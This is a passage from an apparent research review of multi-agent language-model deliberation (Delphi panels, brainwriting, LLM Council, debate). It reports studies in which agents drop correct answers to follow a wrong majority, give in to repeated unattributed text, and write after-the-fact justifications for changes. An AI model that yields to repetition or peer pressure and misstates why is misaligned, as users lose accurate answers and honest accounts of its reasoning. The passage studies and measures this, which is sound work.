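Lorenz and Fritz did run two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. Nobody knows the right answers, so the models' answers can only be compared with human opinion. One study, by Murray and colleagues, asked how likely attackers are to succeed in developing malware with help from AI. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the study's two human panels by 5.0 points on average, and the Claude panel differed from it by 12.8. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart. The models agreed less with the experts about the melting of ice sheets. Both model panels gave a median of about 65 mm for the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts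 gave 120 mm.

The feedback made agents more alike. On a set of questions about ransomware, agents with different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after mediation. Agents with the same persona on different models went from 4.8 points apart to 4.4. This comparison doesn't show whether mixing models protects a panel from convergence, because the GPT and Claude agents were on separate panels and never received one another's feedback.

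Lorenz and Fritz advise users to judge uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and by the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow. Anyone who runs the procedure should therefore save the first-round estimates.

### How a summary removed a correct answer

In one example of what can go wrong, the five Claude agents had to estimate the average ransom in a successful ransomware attack. The information sheet gave the average payment among victims who pay, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30%. The question was meant to be about the average among those who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four agents started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the weakest of five AI systems that might be helping the attackers.

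The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The fifth agent then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." This is almost pure conformity, since the agent cites its position in the group and gives no argument about ransoms.

The mediator could hardly have prevented it, because it never saw the real cause of the disagreement. The four agents with low answers had done the multiplication in their private reasoning and left it out of their written justifications. The GPT-5.1 panel had the same four-to-one split, but the lone agent kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

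All four low GPT-5.1 agents had also started from $165,000, but at least one of them showed the calculation in its written reasons, so the mediator could pass it on. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every agent on both panels started within 6% of $550,000 for the same AI system.

A mediator can pass on only the reasons that agents write down, so it makes sense to ask each agent for its starting point and main assumptions along with its answer. It also makes sense to tell a lone dissenter both how many agents disagree with it and why.

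### Summarising texts instead of numbers

A moderator can't average texts the way it can average ransom amounts. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of organising discussions of news reports, and wrote two sets of instructions for a Delphi moderator that works with texts. Under the simpler set, the moderator must keep every distinct point, merge near-duplicates, and avoid ranking or adding anything. Under the fuller set, it must include reasons on both sides, rare views and open uncertainties. It must also report how widely the agents share each point, but must not call the majority correct.

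For the mechanic's story, the fuller summary would list two drafts with a stowaway and one with seedlings, which would reveal to C that it was in the minority before it had read any arguments. The plainer summary would list the stowaway and the seedlings once each, without showing which idea was more popular. Leaving out the counts seems better for open-ended work, where the number of agents that had an idea is a poor guide to its quality.

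### Passing drafts along a chain

*Brainwriting* does not require a summary, because participants build directly on one another's texts. In a version for people that Bernd Rohrbach published in 1968, six participants each write three ideas in five minutes and then pass their sheets to the right. After six rounds, or half an hour, they have 108 ideas (6 × 3 × 6).

Jiang and colleagues adapted brainwriting for five agents and four stages. Each agent first writes alone. It then receives one anonymous text from another agent and elaborates on it. Each agent passes the result to the next, which elaborates on it again. Finally, each agent privately reviews the chain it has received and writes a synthesis. In the fuller version, agents are also told to add material such as risks, consequences or what might have happened otherwise, which discourages them from merely rephrasing the text.

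Suppose A passes its story to B, B to C, and C to A. A receives C's story about the seedlings and adds a crew member who waters them at night. B receives that version next and adds a reason for the secrecy. C can no longer abandon the seedlings under pressure from the majority, because other models are now revising that story, but C also can't stop B from replacing them.

Brainwriting isn't strictly independent revision, because agents read texts that others have already reworked. But it limits how many texts an agent reads at once, which delays the point at which an agent can notice that an idea is common. With three agents the delay is short, because C has read both stowaway stories by the third stage. The delay is longer in a larger group. Three agents and four stages take 12 calls, the same number as one round of peer review with separate reviews.

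### Anonymous ranking and a chairman

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a program called LLM Council in November 2025 to help him read books with several models at once. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* describes a default council of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each question takes nine model calls. The four models first answer separately, then each evaluates and ranks the anonymous answers, and a "chairman", by default Gemini 3 Pro, writes the final answer from the answers and rankings.

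*LLM Council* (Karpathy, 2025) labels the answers Response A, Response B and so on to hide the models' identities, so that, according to its notes, they "can't play favorites". All four models receive the same list, which includes their own answers, so a model that recognises its own style can still favour itself. The answers are also in the same order for every model. If models tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, the rankings will all be biased towards the same answer. Shuffling the list for each model would be an easy improvement.

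The anonymity ends before the last step, because the chairman's prompt names the model above each answer. The rankings still refer to Response A or Response B, and the program doesn't supply the key, so the chairman has to infer from the order or the content which answer each label refers to. A chairman that is also a council member can identify its own answer.

LLM Council's members review each other's answers, but their feedback goes to the chairman instead of the authors, and no member revises anything. This may be enough for a factual question. For the mechanic's story, asking the chairman to combine all the stories into one comprehensive answer could easily produce a stowaway who grows seedlings. The user can still read each original story in a separate tab.

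Karpathy found the models surprisingly willing to rank another model's answer above their own. But on book chapters, they consistently praised GPT-5.1, which he found too wordy, while he preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. This is one reader's impression, but it illustrates a limit of any such ranking, since models can agree on an answer that serves the user less well.

### Three restrictions on what agents see

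These designs use three restrictions that are easy to run together under the words "anonymous" and "blind".

Anonymity, or hiding who wrote a text, guards against models deferring to a well-known model or favouring their own work, but any content the text carries unintentionally stays visible.

Hiding peers' revisions also helps keep each revision independent. Model C may have read the first drafts from models A and B, but it doesn't learn whether those models moved towards each other afterwards, so it can't follow them.

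The remaining restriction is to give C its peers' critiques of its story, or a summary of the points they raised, instead of their texts. C then has less to copy, but it also can't use a better-written draft to improve its own.

| Design | What agents read from one another | Hides who wrote it? | Hides peers' revisions? | Replaces peers' texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | All current answers, in every round | Optional | No | Usually not; sometimes with a summary |
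| Blind peer review | First drafts, then critiques of their own draft | Not specified | Yes in round one; unclear later | Partly: writers get critiques, but reviewers read full drafts |
| Scalable Delphi | A summary of estimates and reasons | Yes | Yes with two rounds; further rounds would summarise them | Yes, with a summary |
| Brainwriting | One text at a time, including earlier additions | Yes | No | No |
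| LLM Council | All first answers | Yes for the ranking, no for the chairman | Nobody revises | No |

A user can combine the restrictions in different ways. Blind peer review that removes names and uses a fresh prompt for each revision would apply all three restrictions to the writer, although the reviewers would still read complete drafts. Removing names from a debate would apply only one of the restrictions.

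Removing a label does not always hide the author, because agents with personas sometimes mention them. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1 agents referred to their own role or background in 19.4% of their written reasons and Claude agents in 10.0%, while the human experts never did. A mediator can leave such remarks out of its summary, but in peer review the critiques go straight to the writer, so a comment that begins "as an ecological writer" reveals its author. The simplest precaution is to tell reviewers not to mention their persona and to read a few finished prompts before running the whole experiment.

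## How to tell conformity from useful persuasion

The Claude agent that lowered its ransom estimate said it did so because the other estimates were lower. The reason for a change is seldom this clear. An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses may have found an argument convincing, followed the others' answers, or been about to change anyway. In each case, it can write a sensible explanation afterwards.

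Those explanations often come too late to have caused the change in answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among copies of three small open models and forced agents to answer after reading their peers' responses but before writing any reasoning. Among the answers that changed during Qwen3.5-9B's debates, 65.4% had already changed at this point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. An agent that changes its answer this early may have copied its peers, or it may have been convinced by an argument while reading it. A transcript alone can't show which happened, so a user has to vary what the agent sees to find out.

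### Asking again in three ways

The procedure starts by saving an agent's first answer and continuing from it in three copies of the conversation. In the first copy, the agent answers again without seeing anything from its peers. In the second, it sees their answers but not their reasons. In the third, it sees both. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and nothing the agent writes in one copy appears in another.

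In an invented example, an agent answers 100 questions correctly, and all its peers give wrong answers. When the user just asks again, 8 of the agent's 100 answers change. When the agent sees the peers' wrong answers, 25 change, and when it also sees wrong reasons, 30 change. So the peers' answers add 17 changes to the original 8, and the reasons add 5 more.

The 8 changes happened without any influence from peers. A user who skipped this step would attribute all 25 or 30 changes to the peers. The figure doesn't show why the agent changed its answers. It may have been unsure, or it may have taken the repeated question as a hint that it was wrong.

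The agent made the 17 extra changes when it could see the other answers but not the reasons for them, so this figure is the closest measure of conformity. Such changes can still be reasonable, because several matching answers are some evidence that an answer is right, though an agent that gives them weight will sometimes be misled.

The 5 further changes are the net effect of adding wrong reasons, so they are persuasion, but not useful persuasion. The reasons may have affected more than 5 answers. For example, they could have persuaded 10 agents that would have ignored the bare answers, and deterred 5 others that would have copied those answers if they hadn't seen how weak the reasons were.

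Every answer in the example started out correct, so the example can only show harm. A test for useful persuasion also needs agents that start with wrong answers and peers that have right ones. An agent that judges reasons well changes its answer more often when the reasons are sound. If it changes just as often when they are unsound, it isn't judging them, even if many of its changes happen to be improvements.

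### What happened to 5,200 answers

Hao and colleagues ran this procedure with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. They kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 individual answers to track.

They sorted each answer by the least information that changed it, rather than subtracting totals. They counted an answer as unstable if it changed on re-asking, whatever happened in the other copies. If the agent kept its answer on re-asking but switched to a peer's when it saw the answers, they called this "strict conformity". If it switched only when it also saw reasons, they attributed the change to the reasons.

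| What it took to change the answer | Answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 1,687 answers never changed, and 143 followed some other pattern. The unstable answers made up 37% of the total. Of the 3,277 that stayed the same when the question was asked again, 29.3% met the definition of strict conformity.

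The table doesn't support a simple contrast between bad conformity and good persuasion. Following bare answers corrected more mistakes than it caused. Among the answers that changed only when agents saw reasons, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Compared with re-asking, showing full reasoning also left the number of correct majority votes unchanged, turning 107 from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

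An agent can correct a mistake only if a peer offers it the right answer, and 49.2% of the agents with stable wrong answers had no such peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that had the opportunity, adjusting for how many peers shared their first answer. After seeing bare answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents adopted a right one and 24.4% of the right agents adopted a wrong one.

Another of their experiments shows how easily conformity can be mistaken for learning. They took agents with stable wrong answers and showed them four peers' answers without any arguments, controlling how many were right. With no correct peer, 5.6% of agents ended with the right answer. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The agents tended to adopt an answer when more peers gave it, so they did better when the experimenters made more of the peers correct.

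To test whether reasons persuade agents because of their content, Hao and colleagues also gave agents empty ones. In each of 500 cases, a single peer offered a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer in 64.4% of cases, the answer with generic text that solved nothing in 78.2%, and the answer with a plausible but wrong argument in 87.0%. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. So GPT-4o responded partly to the appearance of an argument, while empty text made DeepSeek less likely to switch. The percentages are too high for ordinary debates because of how the cases were chosen, but adding a fourth copy of the conversation with irrelevant reasons to the procedure would take little extra work.

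Results from Qwen3-Plus show why it is better to track individual answers than to subtract overall rates of change. The model changed 74.1% of its answers when re-asked but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtraction would put the peers' effect at minus 26 points. Yet among the answers it kept when re-asked, about 39% switched to a peer's answer. Seeing peers' answers apparently made the model more likely to keep some of its answers and more likely to change others.

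The wording of the re-asking prompt can affect how often a model changes its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, so every copy needs the same instruction. Re-asking several times also helps, because an unstable answer may stay the same on a single re-ask. If that answer later changes and matches a peer's by chance, it will be counted as conformity.

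### Does conformity need other agents?

When an agent sees its peers' answers, it learns that others disagree, and it also reads a different answer, perhaps several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two influences by removing the peers and keeping the text.

One study tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Each model answered, read a short block of text and answered again. When the text was only a request to double-check, the models changed 10.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. With six neutral reminders, they changed 19.7%. With six lines of "The answer is B", where B was wrong and no source was named, they changed 66.5%.

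Labeling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%. Presenting them as the views of a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. So even the most impressive speakers added only 12.9 points to the 66.5% measured for the text without any speaker.

One possible objection is that the model assumes an unattributed line in its prompt comes from the user and changes its answer to agree with them. Hu and Qu placed the same wrong answer inside a corrupted log file, where the model is less likely to make this assumption, and 67.7% of right answers still turned wrong. For two of the models, they also described the lines as an unrelated random string, which reduced the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. This suggests that models treat a stated answer as evidence and give it less weight when the context makes it look irrelevant.

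In the invented example, suppose 22 answers change when the peers' answers appear without any mention of peers. Then only 3 of the 25 changes depend on the presence of other agents. Another 14, beyond the number that re-asking alone produces, come from reading a wrong answer. Both kinds of change harm a debate equally, but telling agents to resist group pressure may not help if they aren't responding to a group.

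The test is harsher than most debates. The models read one wrong answer six times, with no competing answer, and Hu and Qu chose the wrong option that each model already rated most likely. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The 66.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents yield in practice. The test makes a stronger case for including a condition without speakers, because without one researchers can't tell how much of an effect is social.

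### What an agent keeps when it gives in

In Asch's experiment, some subjects gave the majority's answer even though they saw that it was wrong. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for something similar inside language models.

The researchers ask questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain, then to Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again, without anyone having mentioned Spain. As the agent begins its second answer, the researchers apply the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into the words the model is disposed to produce. They check whether the intermediate step ranks among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary,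 which has at least 128,000.

Among agents that had given in, the original step appeared in the top 100 more often than an unrelated control did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ni and Zou do not call this a hidden belief, because the question still mentions the church and a model may work out the country from it, whatever it answers. In fact, when they hid the agent's first answer, the original step was still detectable in all four models, by 25 to 43 points.

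An intervention gives somewhat better evidence that the information mattered. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards the original step. In Qwen3.5-4B, this restored the original answer in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they pushed towards a control. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in the other two models there was no effect. They chose the most effective push strength after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the effect. Still, at least in the smaller Qwen model, some agents seem to have kept the information they needed for the right answer while stating the wrong one.

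A low reading would not prove that an agent was persuaded. When Ni and Zou ordered agents to state a given wrong answer, the original step nearly disappeared in three of the four models, although nobody had argued with them. Internal readings also don't make better votes than stated answers. When copies of each model debated freely, the answers they stated after the first round of debate were more accurate than those the researchers read from their internal activity.

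### Counting losses and gains

In most debate experiments, researchers have no access to a model's internals and count right and wrong answers instead. Yao and colleagues define three measures and apply them to questions with an answer key.

The *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of debates that fail to end with every agent right, counting only debates that begin with disagreement and at least one right answer. The *negative agreement rate* is the share of individual rounds after which no agent is right, counting only rounds that begin the same way. For the *sycophancy score*, GPT-5-mini reads the debate and rates from 0 to 100 how far an agent echoes others without reasoning of its own. This score mostly measures conformity in the sense used here.

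The disagreement collapse rate includes both debates that end in a shared mistake and debates in which the agent with the right answer keeps it but the others never accept it. On commonsense questions, the rate was 81.7% for two Qwen3-32B agents and 43.4% for three, but these figures alone don't show how often agents conformed. Counting the two kinds of debate separately would make conformity easier to detect.

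Across their settings, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score, and concluded that sycophancy causes disagreement to collapse. The two measures overlap too much to establish this. GPT-5-mini is prompted to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and an agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one is likely to fit that description. Without a re-asking control, the measures also don't show which agents would have changed their answers anyway.

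In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates in groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this was still true in the second round. On commonsense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in all ten groups. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on general knowledge questions in a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. On school mathematics, debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups.

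This looks like the reverse of what Hao and colleagues found. In all eight of their combinations of model and test, seeing only peers' answers corrected at least as many mistakes as it caused. Wynn and colleagues included weaker models and mixed strong agents with weak ones. They also counted every change, including those that would have occurred if the models had simply been asked again.

Raw counts can also mislead because a group that starts with mostly right answers has more of them to lose. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives an example in which three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. Debate reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 75.5%, overturning 6 of 152 right majorities and correcting 5 of 48 wrong ones. Although losses outnumbered gains, debate corrected 10.4% of the wrong majorities and overturned only 3.9% of the right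 ones. The numbers are small, but they show why a report should give both rates as well as both counts.

### Why agents yield

A common explanation for conformity is training on human approval, in which people rate a model's replies and further training favours the kinds they prefer. A model trained to please people might also defer to other agents. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this idea by comparing base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text, with versions that had gone through instruction and approval training. The models came from four families, and all of them faced unanimous wrong answers on questions they could answer correctly alone.

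The base models gave in at least as often as their trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gap was clearest for Qwen2.5-7B when the wrong arguments appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier messages, with the base version giving in on 92.0% of questions and the trained version on 37.9%. Approval training therefore can't fully explain why models give in, and in these tests the full course of training usually made them do so less often.

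The comparison doesn't rule out some role for approval training. A base model that reads three speakers agreeing may predict that a fourth will agree, as often happens in human writing. A trained model may give the same answer for a different reason. The experiment also concerned factual answers from a group, so it doesn't show where flattery comes from, such as praise for a weak ending because the author said she was proud of it.

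Another explanation is that models treat other agents' answers as evidence, as Hu and Qu suggest. Two further results fit this view. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama-3.1-8B three unnamed arguments for a wrong answer, and it accepted the wrong answer on 35.75% of questions. Adding a line saying that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81.0%. Naming the models behind the arguments added nothing. Batra and colleagues varied whether a peer was described as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and whether its record on similar questions was described as strong or poor. In all three of their models, the record had more influence than the peer's status.

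If this explanation is right, yielding is sometimes sensible, and the problem is how models weigh the evidence. They seem bad at telling repetition from independent support. In one of Hu and Qu's experiments, a single unattributed line giving a wrong answer turned 91.6% of right answers wrong, while six named speakers who each gave that same answer turned 62.7%.

Hu and Qu found that a model's initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change. Even among correct answers that a model had given a probability above 99%, the unattributed lines changed more than half.

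Agents seem to conform more when they are isolated, much as Asch's subjects did. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. They also tried to encourage accuracy by promising agents a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that turned wrong, and in many cases the number went up.

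Whether an agent can see its own first answer can also have a large effect, but the direction varies by model. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the share of agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B but fell from 90% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Signs to log

Final outputs alone provide none of the evidence above, so users need to save every agent's first version, the material it received and its version after each round. They can then check for some warning signs on any task, but need an answer key to check for others.

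| Sign | What to compare | Usable without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises and accuracy doesn't | Agreement and accuracy before and after each round | Only the rise in agreement |
| Right answers turn wrong | Each agent's answers before and after, and how often each kind of change occurs | No |
| Minority points vanish | Points in the first versions, points in the last, and any objections to those that disappeared | Yes |
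| Agents change more with peers than without | Changes after exposure and changes on re-asking | Yes |

Agents can agree more after debate without becoming much more accurate. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, majority accuracy was at most 1.2 points higher after three rounds than in the first vote, while unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. Batra and colleagues measure independence as a number of effective voters, *n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the three agents' successes and failures. There are three effective voters when the agents succeed and fail independently (ρ = 0), and one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds on questions that had divided the agents at first, debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters and separate reconsideration left 1.70 to 2.10. Calculating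 ρ requires an answer key, but a user without one can still compare agreement after debate with agreement after the agents reconsider alone, and should not count the extra agreement as independent confirmation.

Identifying right-to-wrong changes requires an answer key. Without one, the nearest substitute is to run the same agents and prompts on some questions with known answers. This gives a rough idea of how easily the agents yield to one another, although a model that yields on factual questions may behave differently with stories.

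Disagreement among the first answers warns that a group may abandon a right answer, and detecting it requires no answer key. Li, Liu and Yuen studied 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority. In 88% of pairs containing one debate that lost its right answer and one that kept it, initial disagreement identified the one that lost it. But disagreement also precedes corrections, so it doesn't justify stopping a debate, only inspecting it. In a replay of 6,525 debates, always keeping the original majority would have prevented 251 losses of a right answer but also 804 corrections.

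In open-ended work, the most useful points to track are those that only a minority of agents raise. Batra and colleagues examined cases where two agents agreed at first, a third disagreed, and all three later agreed. The group settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83% of these cases. A user can list the distinct ideas in the first drafts, note which are missing at the end, and check whether an objection explains each loss. An idea that was dropped without any objection is worth reconsidering, though it may simply have been weak.

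The three-way procedure also works for the mechanic's story if the user records whether C keeps the seedlings instead of whether its answer is correct. C revises its draft in three separate copies: alone, after learning only that A and B chose a stowaway, and after reading their arguments. Because the story varies from run to run, each condition needs perhaps twenty repetitions. The user can then swap the ideas, so that C starts with the stowaway and A and B start with the seedlings. If C ends up with a stowaway in both versions, it probably prefers stowaways. If it drops its own idea both times after learning only what the others chose, it is following the majority.

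## Which restrictions on exposure reduce conformity

Wynn and colleagues tried a simple way to stop agents from following the majority, promising them a payoff for correct answers, but it made little difference. Other researchers have changed what agents see, the order in which they work, or the models themselves. Nearly all of them used questions with known answers, so their results are only a guide to what is worth trying for stories, reviews and advice.

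### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

Anonymity usually means hiding which peer wrote an answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, also hid which answer was the agent's own. An ordinary debate prompt presents one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the rest as the opinions of others. Their anonymous prompt lists all the answers in random order as opinions from agents.

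They assume that an agent gives its own answer one weight and a peer's answer another, and that removing the labels makes the weights equal. To test this, they look at cases where an agent and its one peer disagree. They call the share of cases in which the agent next gives the peer's answer "conformity", which here includes genuine persuasion, and the share in which it repeats its own "obstinacy". In their model, the gap between the two is

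conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

where b is the strength of the agent's existing belief in each answer, w is the weight that comes from the label, and T is the total of all beliefs and weights. If the agents are copies of one model, the differences in belief cancel out on average. Without labels the gap should then be close to zero.

Choi and colleagues ran five open models on four sets of questions, with five agents that each read one peer's answer. Labels had the largest effect on Qwen2.5-32B when it answered medical exam questions. With labels, its agents adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, they adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept their own in 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. Labels shifted agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model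 and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B.

The near-zero gap shows that the labels caused the bias, but it doesn't show that agents now judge the arguments. An agent that can't tell which of two answers is its own will pick its own about half the time, even if it chooses at random. Changes in correctness are better evidence. With the labels removed, for the same model and questions, right answers turned wrong 64.3% less often when the peer was wrong, while wrong answers turned right only 14.9% less often when the peer was right.

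One medical question given to copies of Llama-3.1-8B was about a baby who drank cow's-milk formula and still had diarrhoea after a gut infection. The agent correctly blamed a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, although much of the peer's reasoning was about lactose. With labels, the agent re-examined the case and called its own answer correct, then mentioned the peer's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without labels, it kept the correct answer.

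Even so, anonymity left the accuracy of the group's final vote largely unchanged in the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. They had expected this, since removing a label gives the group no new information about the question. In a few cases, an agent lost a correct answer that it had kept when labels were shown, usually because it gave a flawed peer answer the same weight as its own.

### Why the majority keeps its pull

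In those tests each agent read only one peer, so it never faced a majority. In the starship example, C's story has seedlings, while both peers' stories have a stowaway. Ignoring C's prior beliefs, we can assume that its next version depends only on the weight it gives each story. If C gives its own story a weight of 0.6 and each peer's 0.2, the seedlings get 0.6 and the stowaway gets 0.4. Without labels, C can't favor its own story, so each story gets one third and the stowaway's total rises to two thirds. Anonymity therefore makes C more likely to conform in this example.

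Most of the agents in the experiment had the opposite bias and favored their peers' stories over their own. Suppose C gives a weight of 0.4 to each of its two peers' stories, which are about a stowaway, and 0.2 to its own, which is about seedlings. The stowaway stories then have a combined weight of 0.8. Anonymity lowers this to two thirds, because C can't tell which story is its own and weights all three equally. The result is the same if C favored its own story at first, since it still sees two stories about a stowaway and one about seedlings.

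Choi and colleagues derive the same result for any number of peers. When all weights equal *w*, the pull towards the peers that disagree is proportional to *w* × (*d* − *a* − 1), where *d* peers disagree with the agent, *a* peers agree, and the 1 stands for the agent's own answer. Removing labels equalises the weights but does not change *d* or *a*. For C, *d* − *a* − 1 = 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so C is still pulled towards the stowaway.

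*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that disagreement in panels of seven model judges nearly vanished after one round in which each judge saw its six peers' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Showing the verdicts alone reproduced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity. Showing random verdicts with stock justifications reproduced 69%, and 89.5% of the resulting changes followed the random majority. Asking judges to take a second look without showing them their peers' responses reproduced 79.6%. Much of the agreement might therefore have appeared without peer influence, but the results with random verdicts show that a visible majority can also determine which verdict judges switch to.

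Anonymity also failed to stop the outlier from conforming in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panel. To reduce this kind of conformity, a design has to hide how many agents gave each answer or limit how many matching answers an agent reads.

### Choosing who reads whom

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, let software decide, before each new round, which peers' answers go into each agent's prompt. Their system, DEAR, starts by measuring how similar the agents' answers are. Each agent writes out its reasoning and a short conclusion, and the software scores every pair of agents from 0 to 1 for similarity in both. It then calculates how far agent *i* leans towards each peer *j*, and how much uncertainty remains:

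bᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / (Eᵢ + V) and uᵢ = V / (Eᵢ + V)

Here eᵢⱼ is the similarity between agents *i* and *j*, Eᵢ is the sum of agent *i*'s similarities to all its peers, and V is the number of agents. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with C. C's uncertainty is then 3/4 = 0.75, and A's is 3/4.4 = 0.68. C counts as more uncertain only because its answer is less similar to the others, and the calculation does not test which answer is correct.

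A small trained program uses these numbers to decide, for every pair of agents, whether one will read the other's output. A second program sets how much randomness each agent uses in writing. Both programs learn by trial and error from whether the group's final answer is correct, while the language models stay unchanged.

In one physics question, three agents had to infer the number of loops in a diagram from an expression with the factor 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent got this right and the other two said six. In the next round, DEAR showed the correct agent no other answers but showed its answer to the other two. One of them found its mistake in that round and the other a round later. In an ordinary debate, the correct agent would have read two matching wrong answers immediately.

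Wu and colleagues measured how often a minority agent moved to the majority's answer in the next round. The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR for three copies of Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Right agent joins wrong majority, ordinary debate | Same, DEAR | Wrong agent joins right majority, ordinary debate | Same, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
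| Competition mathematics | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| School science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

This is a better result than anonymity produced, because harmful changes fell while useful ones rose. Accuracy also improved, averaging 72.3% with DEAR across four sets of mathematics questions, compared with 65.3% with ordinary debate and 65.2% with a majority vote. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three harder sets, it rose from 49.3% to 62.6%. However, some of the rates in the table must be based on few cases. Ordinary debate got 93.5% of the 400 school mathematics questions right, so few of them can have had a wrong majority.

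It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing which agents read which peers. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system, accuracy fell most when they removed this choice, both when every agent read all the others and when no agent read any. But DEAR also has its own debate prompt, which they did not test separately. A prompt that made agents check their work better would also lead them to lose fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones.

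### Working it out again before reading peers

That prompt tells each agent to rederive the key steps of its answer before it reads its peers' responses. The agent may then consider an objection only if the objection identifies a specific step where a number, formula or factual claim is wrong. An agent with no peer responses to read must instead find its least certain step and work it out again.

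Instructing an agent to rederive its answer before considering its peers' answers does not prevent exposure, because those answers are already in the prompt and a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. The instruction controls only the order in which the agent writes. Its answer may already have changed before it starts writing, as Batra and colleagues found.

Splitting the step into two calls would fix this. In the first call, the agent sees the question and its own answer and checks its work. In the second, it also sees its peers' answers. This adds one call per agent per round. The first call is also the re-asking control for detecting conformity.

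### Rewriting the question when agents copy one another

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, step in only when a debate shows signs of trouble. Their software looks for three:

- Most agents repeat their answers from one round to the next without reaching agreement.
- Most agents swap answers with one another. Asked how Carol is related to her daughter's son, for example, one agent says "grandmother" and the other "mother", and each then adopts the other's answer.
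- An agent takes over a peer's answer, with an explanation that scores above 80% for similarity to the peer's.

Any of these signs can prompt a specially trained copy of GPT-4o to rewrite the question. To create training examples, Pitre and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, the agents' debate about it and the correct answer, and asked for improved versions of the question. They tested each version nine times and kept the best. After training, the rewriter receives only the original question, not the debate, so it can't address what went wrong in the debate.

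The rewritten prompts average about 100 words, up from 30. One question asked which rapper is married to Beyoncé. Agents had given different names for the same man, so the new version asked for his stage name and told agents not to just agree with one another. For a word problem about cinema tickets, the rewriter listed the calculations in order.

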